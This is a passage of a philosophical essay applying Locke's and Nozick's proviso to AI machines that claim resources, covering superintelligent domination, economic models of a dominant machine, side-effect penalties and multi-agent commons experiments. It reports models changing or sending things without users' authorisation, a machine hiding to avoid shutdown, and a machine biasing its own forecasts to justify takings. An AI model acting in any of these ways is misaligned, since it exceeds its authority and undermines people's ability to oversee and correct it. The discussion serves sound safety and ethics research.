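Takings that are each harmless can add up to a wrong, because each uses up some of what the taker must leave for others, even if plenty remains. Herbert Spencer's argument about titles, which Cohen quotes, therefore doesn't carry over to takings. Spencer argued that if one sale can't create a right to something, many sales can't either, since "though nothing be multiplied for ever, it will not produce one".

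Nozick holds that a series of steps can be impermissible even if each step is permissible. He holds that when someone takes part of a vital resource and then buys the rest, the first taking remains legitimate but the steps together violate the proviso.

The argument needs only a small change to its fourth premise to meet this objection. The premise could say that a series of takings is permissible if *all of them together* leave nobody below the baseline. Nozick's limit on accumulation would stop a machine from taking all the drinkable water, because people need to drink, but not from taking all the rock, however powerful the rock made it.

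Nozick may not have seen dominance as a danger of ordinary business. His book describes how one protective agency, a firm that sells protection against crime, could become dominant in its area. He thinks this happens because such agencies use force when their clients come into conflict, and says that "a similar tale cannot be told about other businesses". That seems right about potters, but it is less convincing about a business that controls most of the energy in the solar system, since it could build an army faster than anyone else could respond.

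Nozick also holds that people who forbid others' risky activities for their own security must compensate those they restrict for the resulting disadvantages. Under this principle, a dominant machine that banned everyone else from building a rival machine would owe them compensation for the ban, but it would owe them nothing if it stayed ahead without banning anything.

### Living at another's mercy

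The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to reject the third premise, that a taking is permissible whenever it leaves people no worse off. In his theory, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning without having to take account of the other's interests and opinions. Domination is unchecked power over others, so it differs from dominance, which is a lead in resources. A party can dominate others without ever interfering, just as a horse isn't free when its rider lets it wander, because the rider can pull the reins at any time.

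Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to a superintelligent AI that wishes people well, and compares the people under its power to the pets of a kind owner. A government can rule without dominating its citizens if they can challenge its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. People could do neither with a superintelligence. Sparrow thinks they would be unfree as long as it could harm them, even if it were certain never to want to. They would also have a strong reason to flatter it, and would find it hard to make plans without worrying about how it might react.

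Sparrow writes about intelligence, but a large enough lead in energy or materials could put people in the same position. One could object that if the mere ability to interfere makes people unfree, everyone is already unfree, because a crowd of neighbours could overpower any single person. But a machine that acts as one agent doesn't need anybody's cooperation, while a crowd has to agree on a plan, and some of its members might refuse or warn the victim.

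Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that domination by the right kind of agent might not be so bad. Luck argues that Sparrow's reasoning would also give people reason to hope that God doesn't exist, since even a perfectly good God could interfere in their lives and they could never overthrow him. In another example, humanity becomes decadent and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might become a threat. A friendly AI that can override human wishes stops the attack, while one that can't has to let it happen. Luck thinks the first AI is plainly better, and that people should want as much freedom as they can have while someone is still able to stop them for good reasons, as parents can with children.

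The example shows that domination isn't always the worst outcome, but it gives little support to a claimed right to become dominant. People don't need anyone to own the asteroids in the way that children need parents to look after them. Luck's defence also depends on the dominant party's character, and Luck isn't confident that a superintelligence would have the right character. If it didn't, nobody could correct the mistake.

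Locke himself may have shared Pettit's concern. According to Layman, Locke thought that natural law aims at people's independence from arbitrary power as well as their material comfort. Once money has made large estates possible, everyone is materially better off, but most people can make a living only on terms that a few owners set. The duty of charity doesn't solve this problem, because someone who must choose between an employer's terms and just enough charity to stay alive still depends on the employer's will. Layman also denies that people's consent to using money justifies this result, because Locke held that nobody can consent to another's arbitrary power.

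On Layman's reading, the owners haven't violated anyone's rights, but the outcome is still morally unacceptable, and everyone, including the owners, has a duty to set up a government that can redistribute property. So a party could become dominant without wronging anyone and still not be entitled to keep governing itself. Kant reached a similar conclusion about owners who refuse to join a common authority.

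Layman blames the system instead of any single owner, because if one landowner gave up her estate, her former workers would still depend on the other landowners. This excuse doesn't apply to a dominant machine, which has no fellow owners and could end the dependence by giving up enough of its holdings.

### What the taker can say in reply

A defender can answer that rivals never had a right to stay equal. If two farmers start with the same tools and one becomes much richer through hard work, the other has lost nothing that belonged to them. This is a good reply to anyone who counts every loss of rank as harm. But a right not to live at another's mercy requires much less than a right to equality. The residents of the plateau could accept that the machine was ten times richer than they were, as long as some court or alliance could still hold it to account.

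Another reply is that every success leaves rivals slightly worse off. A new graduate makes other people's degrees less valuable, and a better potter takes customers from a worse one. If losses like these broke the proviso, it would forbid almost everything people do. One way to avoid this is to ignore ordinary losses of rank and count only the loss of people's combined ability to resist. If a machine's share of the world's resources grows from 10 to 11 per cent, other people will hardly notice. At some higher share, they lose the ability to resist altogether. It would be hard to say exactly where that point lies, but a limit set well below it wouldn't interfere with potters or graduates.

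The defender can also offer compensation, which Nozick allows. Money can make up for lost income, but it can't restore people's ability to resist if the payer remains dominant. To restore that ability, the machine would have to give them some of its power. Suppose the machine has 1,020 units of power, the residents have 30, and they need at least half as much as the machine to resist it. The machine would have to give them 320 units, leaving it with 700 and them with 350, so fully compensating them for its dominance would end that dominance.

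If the residents preferred money, they would also need a way to make the machine keep paying. A court could enforce a debt against a rich neighbour but not against a party that nobody can resist, so the machine's payments would be more like an allowance that it could stop at any time. The machine could promise never to stop, and the promise might be worth a lot if the machine would lose a lot by breaking it. Bales mentions that a group of AI systems could set up institutions that limited its members' power over humans. Such arrangements are much easier to secure while the leader still needs others' agreement, or while someone can still punish it.

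### Why a dominant machine might leave people something

Even without courts, a dominant party may have selfish reasons for restraint. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models a superintelligence that aims to make something like paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which humans own, and can either buy it or steal it. Thompson considers four situations, each worse for humans than the one before.

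In the first case, humans can still punish theft. The machine prefers stealing to trading, but only if it goes unpunished, so it trades when the threat of punishment is credible. The threat is credible only if humans are better off punishing a theft than tolerating it.

In the second, the machine is too strong to punish, but it has equally strong rivals elsewhere. If it takes everything, people will move some of their production to a rival that takes less. Let S be what the machine gains by taking everything this year, T what it gains each year by taking a moderate amount, and s what it gains each later year after people have left. Its discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much it values a gain next year compared with the same gain now. It takes the moderate amount if

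δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. Taking everything brings in 60 more this year but 30 less in every later year. The machine holds back if δ is at least two thirds, which means it values 100 units next year at 67 or more today. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft", because the strong compete for people by robbing them less.

In the third situation, people have nowhere to go. They may be unable to move, the machines may have agreed not to compete, or one machine may be far stronger than the rest. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a secure ruler has an interest in the prosperity of the people it takes from. If the machine takes everything, people will produce less next year, so a patient machine taxes them instead. The condition has the same form as before, but the loss now comes from people working less rather than leaving. The model doesn't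 quantify how much people gain from having somewhere to go. A machine with rivals would presumably take less, because a monopolist risks only that people will work less.

The last situation is a single encounter, in which the machine has no interest in future production. It will steal any surplus people have made, so they make only what they need to survive. Thompson draws on Peter Leeson's study of bandits in west central Africa. The machine can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet, but it can pay people in advance to produce some. It does so if it is patient enough to wait for delivery, and otherwise leaves them alone.

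Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three failures at once: people can't punish the machine, they can't leave, and it is impatient. If a first mover became dominant, people by definition couldn't punish it, and if it also owned every place they could go, they couldn't leave. So people have a reason to care about unowned places they aren't using. Even if an empty region of space is worth little as a source of materials, it may be worth a great deal as a refuge or as a place where a rival could set up.

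That would leave patience as the only protection. Thompson expects a machine to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, and expects people to keep doing some work more cheaply than it could. But patience protects people only if the machine has no better use for the land and energy they take up. Suppose the machine collects 40 a year from them in tax. It could spend 100 once to clear the land and install equipment that would earn 60 a year. The extra 20 a year would repay the cost in five years, so a very patient machine would evict them, while a less patient one might not.

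Bales makes the related point that an AI system has a reason to try to control people only if it is strong enough to succeed but still wants their labour or fears their resistance. Systems above this "Goldilocks zone" would have less reason to control people, but also less reason to avoid harming them. Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient machine that harms people only as a side effect, for example by polluting, and suggests that people might bribe it to stop. But they would need to offer something it couldn't easily get for itself.

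Even Thompson's better outcomes would be poor by Pettit's standard. The model gives some reason to think that a dominant machine wouldn't destroy people, but no reason to think they would be free. Thompson notes that the same reasoning applies to slavery, since a patient owner would feed, heal and educate its slaves if that made them more productive.

### The rest of the solar system

Suppose a machine takes everything in the solar system except the Earth, including the Moon, the other planets, the asteroids and all the sunlight that would have missed the Earth. People keep everything they have now, including their satellites. The machine asks them for nothing, but nobody could resist if it later took their property or made demands. The table shows what each reading would allow.

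| Reading | May the machine keep it all? | What the answer depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worse-off, compared with open space | Yes, at first | When others would have begun to use these resources |
| Worse-off, compared with a world without property | Yes | Whether life on Earth stays above a very low standard |
| Spafford's strict proviso | No, except for things nobody else would ever have reached | How far others would have got without the machine |
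| Equal share, without payment | No | How many claimants there are |
| Equal share, with payment | Yes, if it pays for nearly all of it | What the resources are worth |
| Fair share, with independence | Probably not | Whether people's livelihoods are safe from the machine |
| Sufficiency | Yes, if everyone has enough | Where the line is, and whether anyone on Earth is below it |
| Usable powers | Yes | Whether people can still put their abilities to use on Earth |
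| No domination | No | Whether anyone can hold the machine to account |

Under the worse-off reading, the machine may take Jupiter because nobody is using it. If people's situation is instead compared with one in which space stayed open, the machine will owe them something from the date when they would have begun to use what it took, but by then nobody will be able to make it compensate them.

The equal-share reading is much more demanding. If about eight billion people had equal shares of the Sun's output, each would be entitled to nearly 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, more than a quarter of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The strict version would let the machine keep only one such share, and only if it counted as a claimant. If it may keep the rest by paying a market price, it could pay very little, because without rival bidders the price of sunlight far from Earth would be close to zero.

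Even a fair price wouldn't prevent dominance. Cohen points out that if people owned themselves and started with equal resources, differences in talent, luck, patience and willingness to take risks would eventually let some of them hire the others. Equal shares of the solar system would give people a much better start, but a machine that used its share far more productively could still end up much richer than they are.

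Under the sufficiency reading, the machine might owe something straight away, since many people on Earth don't have enough now. A property system that let one owner hold about two billion times the Earth's sunlight while people went hungry would be hard to justify to them. The machine could provide the remedy with a tiny share of what it holds and then keep the rest.

The fair-share reading is stricter because it also requires independence. A machine that controlled a vast swarm of collectors around the Sun could block the sunlight that life on Earth depends on. The historical shadow of Nozick's proviso and an ordinary rule against harming people would both forbid this. But people on Earth would be independent only if the machine could not shade the planet, or at least could not do so before anyone could stop it.

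Bales considers a larger version of this case, in which humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources and AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People might live well but would have no say in nearly everything that happened afterwards. Bales calls this disenfranchisement and leaves open how bad it would be. If the AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered humans, it might even be just for them to have more influence once they existed, though people could still have good reason not to create them. Influence over the future is also a position-defined good, since one party's share can grow only if another's shrinks.

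Only the rule against domination condemns the taking because of the machine's strength. Under this rule, the machine would have to leave others enough to resist it, but how much is unclear. If weapons in space favour the defender, people might be safe with a few well-placed asteroids and a small part of the Sun's light. If weapons favour the attacker, people might need nearly as much as the machine has.

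## Writing the proviso as a rule for a machine

Each of these readings can restrain a machine only if somebody can work out what that reading permits in a given case. Applying the worse-off reading requires knowing who the others are, what each could have done without the taking, and what each can do after it.

### A constraint on expected outcomes

Suppose a machine is deciding whether to take a resource or leave it open to everyone. One way to write the worse-off reading is that the machine may take the resource only if

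E[Uᵢ(t) | take] ≥ E[Uᵢ(t) | leave], for every i in N and every t from 0 to T

The symbols have these meanings:

- N is the set of people, or other beings, for whom the machine must leave enough, and i is any one of them.
- t is the time since the taking, and T is how far ahead the machine looks.
- Uᵢ(t) is the most that i could get at time t by the best means open to them. It includes purchases and compensation, minus whatever those cost.
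- "Take" is the machine's whole plan with the taking in it, and "leave" is the same plan without the taking.
- E[… | …] is the average over the possible futures under a plan, with each future weighted by its probability.

The condition is a side constraint, because the machine doesn't have to raise anybody's U and may choose any plan that passes. On the plateau, the machine that encloses 90 units passes if it sells power, because 12 is more than 10, and fails if it sells nothing, because 3.3 is less than 10. The condition has to hold for each resident separately.

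On the sufficiency reading, the right-hand side becomes a fixed amount, such as 8 units. On Mack's reading, U must measure people's ability to act on the world instead of the power they receive.

The result can depend on T, the number of years the calculation covers. If the residents would learn to use the rock under the plateau in sixty years, a machine with T set to twenty will calculate that taking all the rock leaves them no worse off.

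An average can also hide a serious risk. If the machine's power supply gives each resident 12 units with a probability of 90 per cent and nothing otherwise, the average is 10.8 and the taking passes. A designer could add a second condition:

P(Uᵢ(t) < m | take) ≤ P(Uᵢ(t) < m | leave)

Here P is a probability and m is the least a person can manage on, say 8 units. If the residents' own panels almost never deliver less than that, the gamble now fails the test.

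### Penalties for side effects

Computer scientists began working on a similar comparison in the 2010s, in research on side effects. A robot whose only instruction is to cross a room quickly may break a vase on the way, because nobody told it to avoid the vase. The researchers weren't writing about property, and the link to Locke's proviso is an interpretation they don't make themselves.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed to charge a machine for putting possible situations out of its own reach. Their penalty is

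d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b, s) − R(c, s), 0)

S is the set of possible states of the machine's small world, |S| is the number of those states, and the sum runs over every state s. R(x, s) measures how easily the machine can get from state x to state s, from 1 if it is already there to 0 if it can never get there. The current state is c, and b is a baseline state. If the machine pushes a box into a corner and can't get it out again, it can no longer reach many states, so d is large. The machine maximises its ordinary reward minus β × d, where β is a weight the designer chooses.

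Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the machine some extra goals that it never pursues, and charges it for any change in how well it could pursue them:

penalty = Σ |Qⱼ(s, a) − Qⱼ(s, ∅)|

Qⱼ(s, a) is how well the machine could do on extra goal j after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The extra goals can be random, and in small grid worlds five of them were enough to prevent most of the unwanted side effects.

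Both penalties measure what the machine itself can still do, whereas the proviso is about what other people can do. A machine that fences the light on the plateau can quickly open its own fence again, so relative reachability penalises it very little, and not at all in the version that ignores how long it takes to get back. Attainable utility preservation would penalise the machine because having 90 units of light makes it more able to pursue its goals. Turner and colleagues penalise gains in ability as well as losses because a machine that hides to avoid being switched off also becomes more able to pursue its goals. But the method would penalise the machine just as much for taking the same amount of power from rock that nobody else could ever use, and Nozick's proviso allows that. In that respect the method is closer to the rule against domination than to the proviso.

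A penalty also differs from a constraint in that a large enough reward can outweigh it. If β is 50 and a taking produces a d of 0.2, the penalty is 10, and the machine will go ahead whenever the reward for the taking exceeds 10. Krakovna and colleagues chose a penalty because a machine forbidden to do anything irreversible could not break eggs to make an omelette. The proviso is less strict than a ban on irreversible actions, since breaking an egg usually leaves nobody worse off.

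### Three baselines and how each fails

Philosophers disagree about the baseline, and engineers have had to pick one. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in grid worlds built to expose their faults.

The starting-state baseline compares the world with how it was when the machine began. In one test, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, nobody can restore the starting state, so the machine takes the sushi off the belt.

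The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the machine had never done anything. In another test, the machine earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the end of a belt. The vase would have broken without the machine, so leaving it unbroken counts as a side effect. To avoid that side effect, the machine puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

The stepwise inaction baseline is what would happen if the machine did nothing at the current step, given everything it has already done. The rescued vase is then part of the baseline, so the machine has no reason to break it. But doing nothing can be disastrous. If the machine is driving on a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash, so spilling coffee over the seats counts as harmless by comparison.

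These baselines have the same faults when used for the proviso. In every row of the table, the residents started with 10 units each. The figure in brackets is what the baseline would give them.

| What happens | Each resident gets | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haze dims the plateau, and the machine takes nothing | 6 | Breach (10) | No breach (6) | No breach (6) |
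| The machine clears dust that would have left them 3 each, then fences most of the light | 4 | Breach (10) | No breach (3) | Breach (10) |
| They have sold their panels and rely on the machine, which raises its prices | 1 | Breach (10) | Breach (10) | No breach (0) |

Each of the three baselines gets one row wrong. The "leave" plan in the constraint avoids these mistakes because it removes only the taking and keeps everything else the machine does. The residents would then have 6, 10 and 10 units, assuming they sold their panels because of the fence. This baseline is harder to compute, since somebody has to decide which of the machine's acts belong to the taking and what resulted from those acts.

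The stepwise baseline also lets small losses accumulate if the rule tolerates them. Suppose a machine may lower a resident's power by 1 per cent at each step, compared with doing nothing at that step. After a hundred steps, a resident who began with 10 units could be left with about 3.7.

None of these methods was ready for use outside a gridworld. Krakovna and colleagues say their exact measure is intractable in more complex environments because it requires computing how reachable every state is from every other state.

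### What other people can still do

Later work moved closer to the proviso by looking at people other than the machine. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, reward a machine partly for how well others can do after it has finished. One of their formulas adds this term to the machine's reward:

Σ P(V) × min(V(end), V(start))

Each V is a guess about how well some other agent can do from a given state, and P(V) is the probability that the guess is right. Because of the "min", the machine loses reward when it makes somebody worse off than at the start but gains nothing by making them better off. This is close to Nozick's proviso with a starting-state baseline. Another of their formulas counts only the worst-off agent. A later paper, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), gives the example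 of a robot cook in a shared student kitchen, which shouldn't finish the milk if others might need some. As with the earlier penalties, a designer chooses the weights, and the robot will still finish the milk if its own dish is given enough weight.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measures a bystander's influence without guessing her goals. It calculates how much information her actions carry about what happens next. If she chooses at random among four moves that lead to four different places, the figure is 2 bits. If a machine stops her from moving, every choice leads to the same place and the figure is zero. This measure fits Mack's proviso better than Nozick's because it measures people's power to act, regardless of how comfortable they are.

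Yang and colleagues trained assistants to help one user on a five-by-five grid with a bystander present. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant capability. Some assistants inferred the user's goal and pursued it, while others tried to increase the user's own influence. The most capable assistants could freeze the bystander for three steps. Compared with an assistant that moved at random, they reduced the bystander's influence in 96 per cent of layouts when they pursued the user's inferred goal and in 27 per cent when they tried to increase the user's influence. The rates for less capable assistants fell within that range.

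The random assistant is an odd baseline for a proviso. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant learns to leave the box alone because the user never needs that corner. A random assistant sometimes moves the box by accident, so by comparison the trained assistant counts as having disempowered the bystander. Under Nozick's proviso, the trained assistant owes her nothing because it hasn't taken anything from her.

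In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues also rewarded the assistant equally for the user's influence and the bystander's. They looked at 106 layouts in which the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's influence rose in 52 per cent of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user did noticeably worse. A side constraint might harm the user less, since it would require the assistant only to avoid reducing the bystander's influence.

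### What the machine would have to know

The constraint depends on what others could have done with a resource, and that depends on what people know. Varden (2010), in *Lockean Freedom and the Proviso’s Appeal to Scientific Knowledge*, points out that before people knew about iron, the ore in a mountain wasn't a resource. Once somebody discovers iron, a person who took the mountain earlier may have taken far too much. Every discovery could therefore change which takings count as fair, including those made long ago.

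Varden asks how everyone is supposed to get the knowledge needed to apply the proviso. On Locke's account, a scientist's findings are the product of her own labour, so others have no automatic right to them. If she must publish them for this purpose, she is no longer free to choose what to do with her own work.

That objection has less force against a machine, which may have no claim to choose its own ends, although its principal could still complain about giving away valuable research. But somebody must decide whose knowledge to assume when the machine works out what the residents could have done. Suppose only the machine knows how to get 1,000 units of power from the rock under the plateau. If the rule assumes the residents' own knowledge, the rock is worth nothing to them. If it assumes the machine's knowledge, each resident could have had another 333 units. Nozick's example of the medical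 researcher suggests using the residents' own knowledge, as it would have developed without the machine. The machine would then have to forecast other people's discoveries despite having an interest in the result.

### An interest in a favourable estimate

Varden describes a geologist who suspects that her work will upset people's claims to land, and so decides not to survey the land of her friends and family. She tells no lies, but other people's property depends on her choice of research. A machine could do the same by studying only the uses of rock that it expects to fail, or by stopping its forecasts as soon as one supports the taking.

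Even a machine with no such bias will make too many harmful takings if it carries out every taking it estimates to be harmless. Suppose it considers 100 takings, each of which would leave somebody 1 unit worse off. Its estimates are right on average, but their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 unit. About 16 of the 100 will look harmless, and the machine will carry those out.

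A safety margin makes harmful takings less likely to pass, but it also blocks many harmless ones. If the machine may take only when it estimates that everyone will gain at least 2 units, a taking that leaves somebody 1 unit worse off will pass about once in 740 times, but the rule will also block about 98 per cent of takings that affect nobody.

Another remedy is to have overseers other than the agent make the estimate. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation so that several weaker overseers score each action a stronger agent proposes. The system becomes more cautious after a harmful action and less cautious after a safe one, which keeps the long-run rate of harm below a chosen target. This suits small, frequent mistakes much better than a taking like the occupation of all the Moon's sunlit peaks, where one mistake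 could be permanent and the system would become more cautious too late.

### Who owns the amber

A machine must decide whether a thing already has an owner before it applies the proviso. In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared how people and language models judge ownership. They wrote 42 scenarios in which two or more parties have some claim to the same thing, and asked 108 people in China and 24 model configurations to divide 100 points of ownership among the claimants.

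The similarity score is 1 when two sets of answers are identical, and a score of 0.7 means that on average 30 of the 100 points would have to move to make them match. Two people scored 0.7002 on average, a person and a model 0.6982, and two models 0.8290. So a model agrees with a person about as well as another person does, but models agree with each other much more. If many machines relied on the models' judgments, they would tend to make the same mistakes.

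In one scenario about first possession, A digs a piece of amber out of wet sand on a public beach, but a wave carries it away before A can pick it up. B later finds it nearby and takes it. The typical human answer gave B all 100 points. The models split into two groups, centred on 40 and 70 points for B, so they gave A substantial credit for finding and uncovering amber that A never held. A machine that reasoned this way about asteroids might treat a survey or a trial dig as a partial claim, which would favour those with the best telescopes.

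The models also gave labour more weight than people did when the material was valuable. In one group of scenarios, someone makes an object from another person's material. People gave the maker 43 points less for a gold necklace than for a rabbit woven from grass, while the models gave 21 points less. The old objection to Locke, that work on a valuable resource shouldn't earn the worker the whole of it, seems to affect the models' judgments less than people's.

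The study doesn't test whether models would act on these judgments. Most of the scenarios concern everyday objects, and the participants all came from one country. The study also provides no evidence about whether models accept anything like the proviso, because the task was to say who owns a thing, not how much anyone may take or what must remain for others.

### Enough for each, too little for all

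The constraint can fail even if every machine obeys it and estimates correctly. In GovSim, a common test for language models, several agents share a fishery, a pasture or a river. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a version in which the pool holds up to 100 units. Each agent privately chooses how much to take, and whatever remains doubles, up to 100. If the pool falls below 5, it collapses.

Suppose ten agents each want 8 units. An agent that considers only its own taking calculates that 92 units will remain and that the pool will be full again next round, so it concludes that it has left everyone else as much as before. But all ten make the same calculation, and together they take 80 units. The remaining 20 grow back to only 40, which leaves 4 units for each agent in the next round.

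An agent could avoid this by asking what would happen if everyone took as much as it plans to. The pool recovers fully if the agents leave 50 units, so each of the ten may take 5. Some versions of GovSim give the agents a hint of this kind. *Theory of Scene* removes it, because agents that can coordinate should work it out for themselves. The test also requires an accurate count of the agents. If there are really twenty and each takes 5, the pool is empty after one round.

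Larger groups make each agent's share of the damage harder to see. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which each agent can take either a modest amount or twice as much. If all agents take the modest amount, the stock recovers completely. If one agent in a group of four doubles its take, the next round begins with 84 per cent of the full stock. If one agent in a group of 64 does so, the next round begins with 99 per cent. Almost any rule would count that as leaving enough, but if all 64 agents double their take, nothing is left.

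Willis and colleagues told three models to be either selfish or public-spirited, then had them write strategies for this game and two others. They then simulated users who copied whichever kind of assistant was earning more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone ended up with little. The selfishness came from the instructions and the copying, so the result is evidence about competition between users more than about the models' preferences. Willis and colleagues mention a similar case outside simulations, in which AI crawlers competed to download training data from small code-hosting sites and knocked some of those sites offline.

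Models can also exhaust a resource when nobody has told them to be selfish. *Cooperate or Collapse*, the 2024 paper that introduced GovSim, found that only a small fraction of models sustained the shared resource. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most of the failures occurred because the models couldn't reason about the long-term effects of taking.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the plateau. Four copies of the same model shared a renewable energy reserve, each instructed to keep its own electricity supply going, and they couldn't communicate. When their combined demand was no higher than the reserve's fastest rate of renewal, all three families of models preserved it. When demand was 20 per cent above that rate, the models asked for an average of 1.21 times the rate over the first twelve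 rounds. By rounds 5 to 7, the reserve had fallen below the level at which it renews fastest.

The agents took so much that they harmed themselves as well as each other. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even purely self-interested users would have preserved the reserve if they valued service in the next round at 95 per cent of service now. Two of the three models were lightweight, and stronger ones may plan better. But better planning wouldn't remove the problem when takers gain at others' expense.

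Sometimes no division of a resource leaves everyone enough. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets five agents write rules for a shared fishery and vote on them. In one setting, the fishery can't support all five. The agents readily drafted laws that would remove some members and save the rest, but they almost never passed them. A sufficiency proviso would not help in this setting, because it forbids any taking that leaves someone without enough, and that rules out every taking that could save some of the agents.

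### Taking no more than the task needs

A much simpler rule is that a machine may take only what its task requires. Computer security has long had a version of this rule, called least privilege, which gives a program only the authority it needs for its job. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) extends it to things an agent acquires while working, such as accounts, computing power and other agents.

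In one of their examples, an agent is allowed to spend twenty dollars on a single computer that can only read data. The payment and delivery are in order, but the computer arrives with an administrator's credentials. Their system holds each new resource in quarantine until it has checked what the resource can do. It also adds up everything acquired under the same authority, so an agent allowed one helper can't sign up four free ones under four names. In tests with prepared cases, the system accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones.

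Current models don't keep to their tasks reliably without such checks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 per cent of runs, the model changed or sent something without the user's authorisation. Much of this came from ambiguous requests that the model should have asked about first. On tasks designed to draw a model into extra work, such as updating an internal ticket when the user only wanted a reply to a customer, this happened in 11 per cent of runs. These were small oversteps made in the course of helping the user, and none involved claiming an unowned resource.

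The task rule lets a machine take only what its job needs, so applying it requires no baseline and no forecast of other people's discoveries. If the job takes 40 units of sunlight, the machine may enclose only 40, even though Nozick's proviso would let it have 70 without paying anyone. This removes the reason to take resources just in case, and a machine with a modest goal might otherwise become dominant by doing so.

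But the rule doesn't account for anyone except the principal. If the job takes 90 units, the machine may enclose 90 and leave the residents with 3.3 each. If the job is to earn as much money as possible, there is no limit, just as money removed the limit that spoilage placed on Locke's farmers. A designer could combine the two rules and let the machine take whichever amount is smaller. It would then get 40 units for the first job and 70 for each of the other two, unless it compensated the residents for taking more.

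Even the combined rule fails in the earlier case of nine machines taking 10 units each, if they act at the same moment for nine different principals and each needs all 10 units for its job. Zhu and Wang's system would add up the nine takings only if they came under the same authority, which they don't here, and the residents again end up with 3.3 units each.

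## Dividing unowned resources before anyone takes them

Nine machines can each pass the proviso's test and still leave the residents of the plateau with too little, because each machine judges only its own taking. People could avoid this by agreeing who may claim what before anyone takes anything. Suppose the three residents each receive a claim to a third of the plateau's 100 units of light before any machine arrives. Each uses 10 units and has 23.3 to spare. As before, a spare unit is worth 0.2 units of power to a resident and 0.8 to a machine, so a machine that wants all 70 spare units has to rent them at a price between those values. At a price of 0.5, the residents together receive 35 units of power, which leaves each with about 21.7 units in all. Under Nozick's proviso, the machine could have enclosed the same 70 units without paying the residents anything.

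Dividing the resources in advance also removes the need for a baseline, since nobody has to work out what the residents would have done without the machine. But people have to agree on the division, and somebody has to enforce it.

### Rent for everyone

Thomas Paine's *Agrarian Justice* (1797) contains an early scheme of this kind. Paine held that the uncultivated earth was the common property of mankind and that a farmer owned only the improvements, so every owner of cultivated land owed the community a ground-rent. A national fund would pay everyone, rich or poor, £15 at the age of 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50, because the money was compensation for a lost inheritance, not charity. Paine planned to collect the money from estates when their owners died. Like Otsuka's rule for each generation, this would never raise anything from a machine, because a machine does not die.

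Rebecca Lowe's *Space Invaders* (2022), a paper for the Adam Smith Institute, proposed renting out plots on the Moon. Rent suits places like the sunlit peaks, which stay valuable however long someone uses them. As with distant sunlight, a lone bidder would pay almost nothing for a peak, but if leases lasted twenty years, rivals could bid when the first one ended.

Rent's main weakness is that it charges for a large holding but doesn't prevent one. A machine that outbid everyone for every peak would owe humanity a dividend, but people would receive it only as long as someone could make the machine pay.

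Jai Vipra has proposed a rent on data. The proviso supports this less well than it supports a rent on land, because a company that trains a model on public writing leaves all of it for the next company. A data rent needs some other justification, such as the fact that people wrote the material.

### Common property, with or without an authority

Under common ownership, nobody may take any part of a resource until an authority acting for all the owners licenses it. The deep seabed works this way for countries that joined the convention, and the Moon Agreement was meant to do the same for the Moon. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* explains that the agreement's principle of common heritage allows for redistribution from countries with space programmes to countries without them, and is also meant to protect future generations.

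Unlike a rent collector who accepts the highest bid, an authority can refuse an applicant. On the plateau, it could license each machine to use at most 20 units of light, whatever the machine offered. Common ownership is therefore better than rent at preventing dominance. But the countries most able to reach a resource have the least to gain from joining such a scheme, and so far they have stayed out of the Moon Agreement. An authority that did work would be worth capturing, because whoever controlled the licences would decide who could grow.

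People may not need an authority to create common property. Lockeans usually assume that taking a thing makes it private, but Billy Christmas argues in *Ambidextrous Lockeanism* (2020) that the natural right to appropriate doesn't favour private ownership over common property. If a farmer can come to own a field by using it, a village can come to own a pasture by sharing it. So residents who had shared the plateau's light for years under their own customs might already own it together. The machine would then be trespassing, and the question of what it must leave for others wouldn't arise.

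This approach protects only what people already use. The residents could claim the 30 units they draw, but probably not the other 70, and no community could claim an asteroid, because none has ever used one. A thousand copies of one machine could also found a commons this way. Any group can exclude newcomers as firmly as a single owner can, so such a commons still needs a proviso.

### Putting off the large claims

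It may be easier to agree that nobody should claim much yet. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, shares Davidson's worry that a single country or company could make a temporary lead permanent by grabbing the solar system's unowned resources. He considers temporary or conditional restrictions. For example, states could agree that any party whose collectors in space produce more than a hundredth of the power the world now uses must stop building until the others approve.

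The best argument for such a rule is that nobody yet knows who will lead. A state that may come second has a good reason to sign, and the eventual leader is much more likely to sign now than after its lead is clear.

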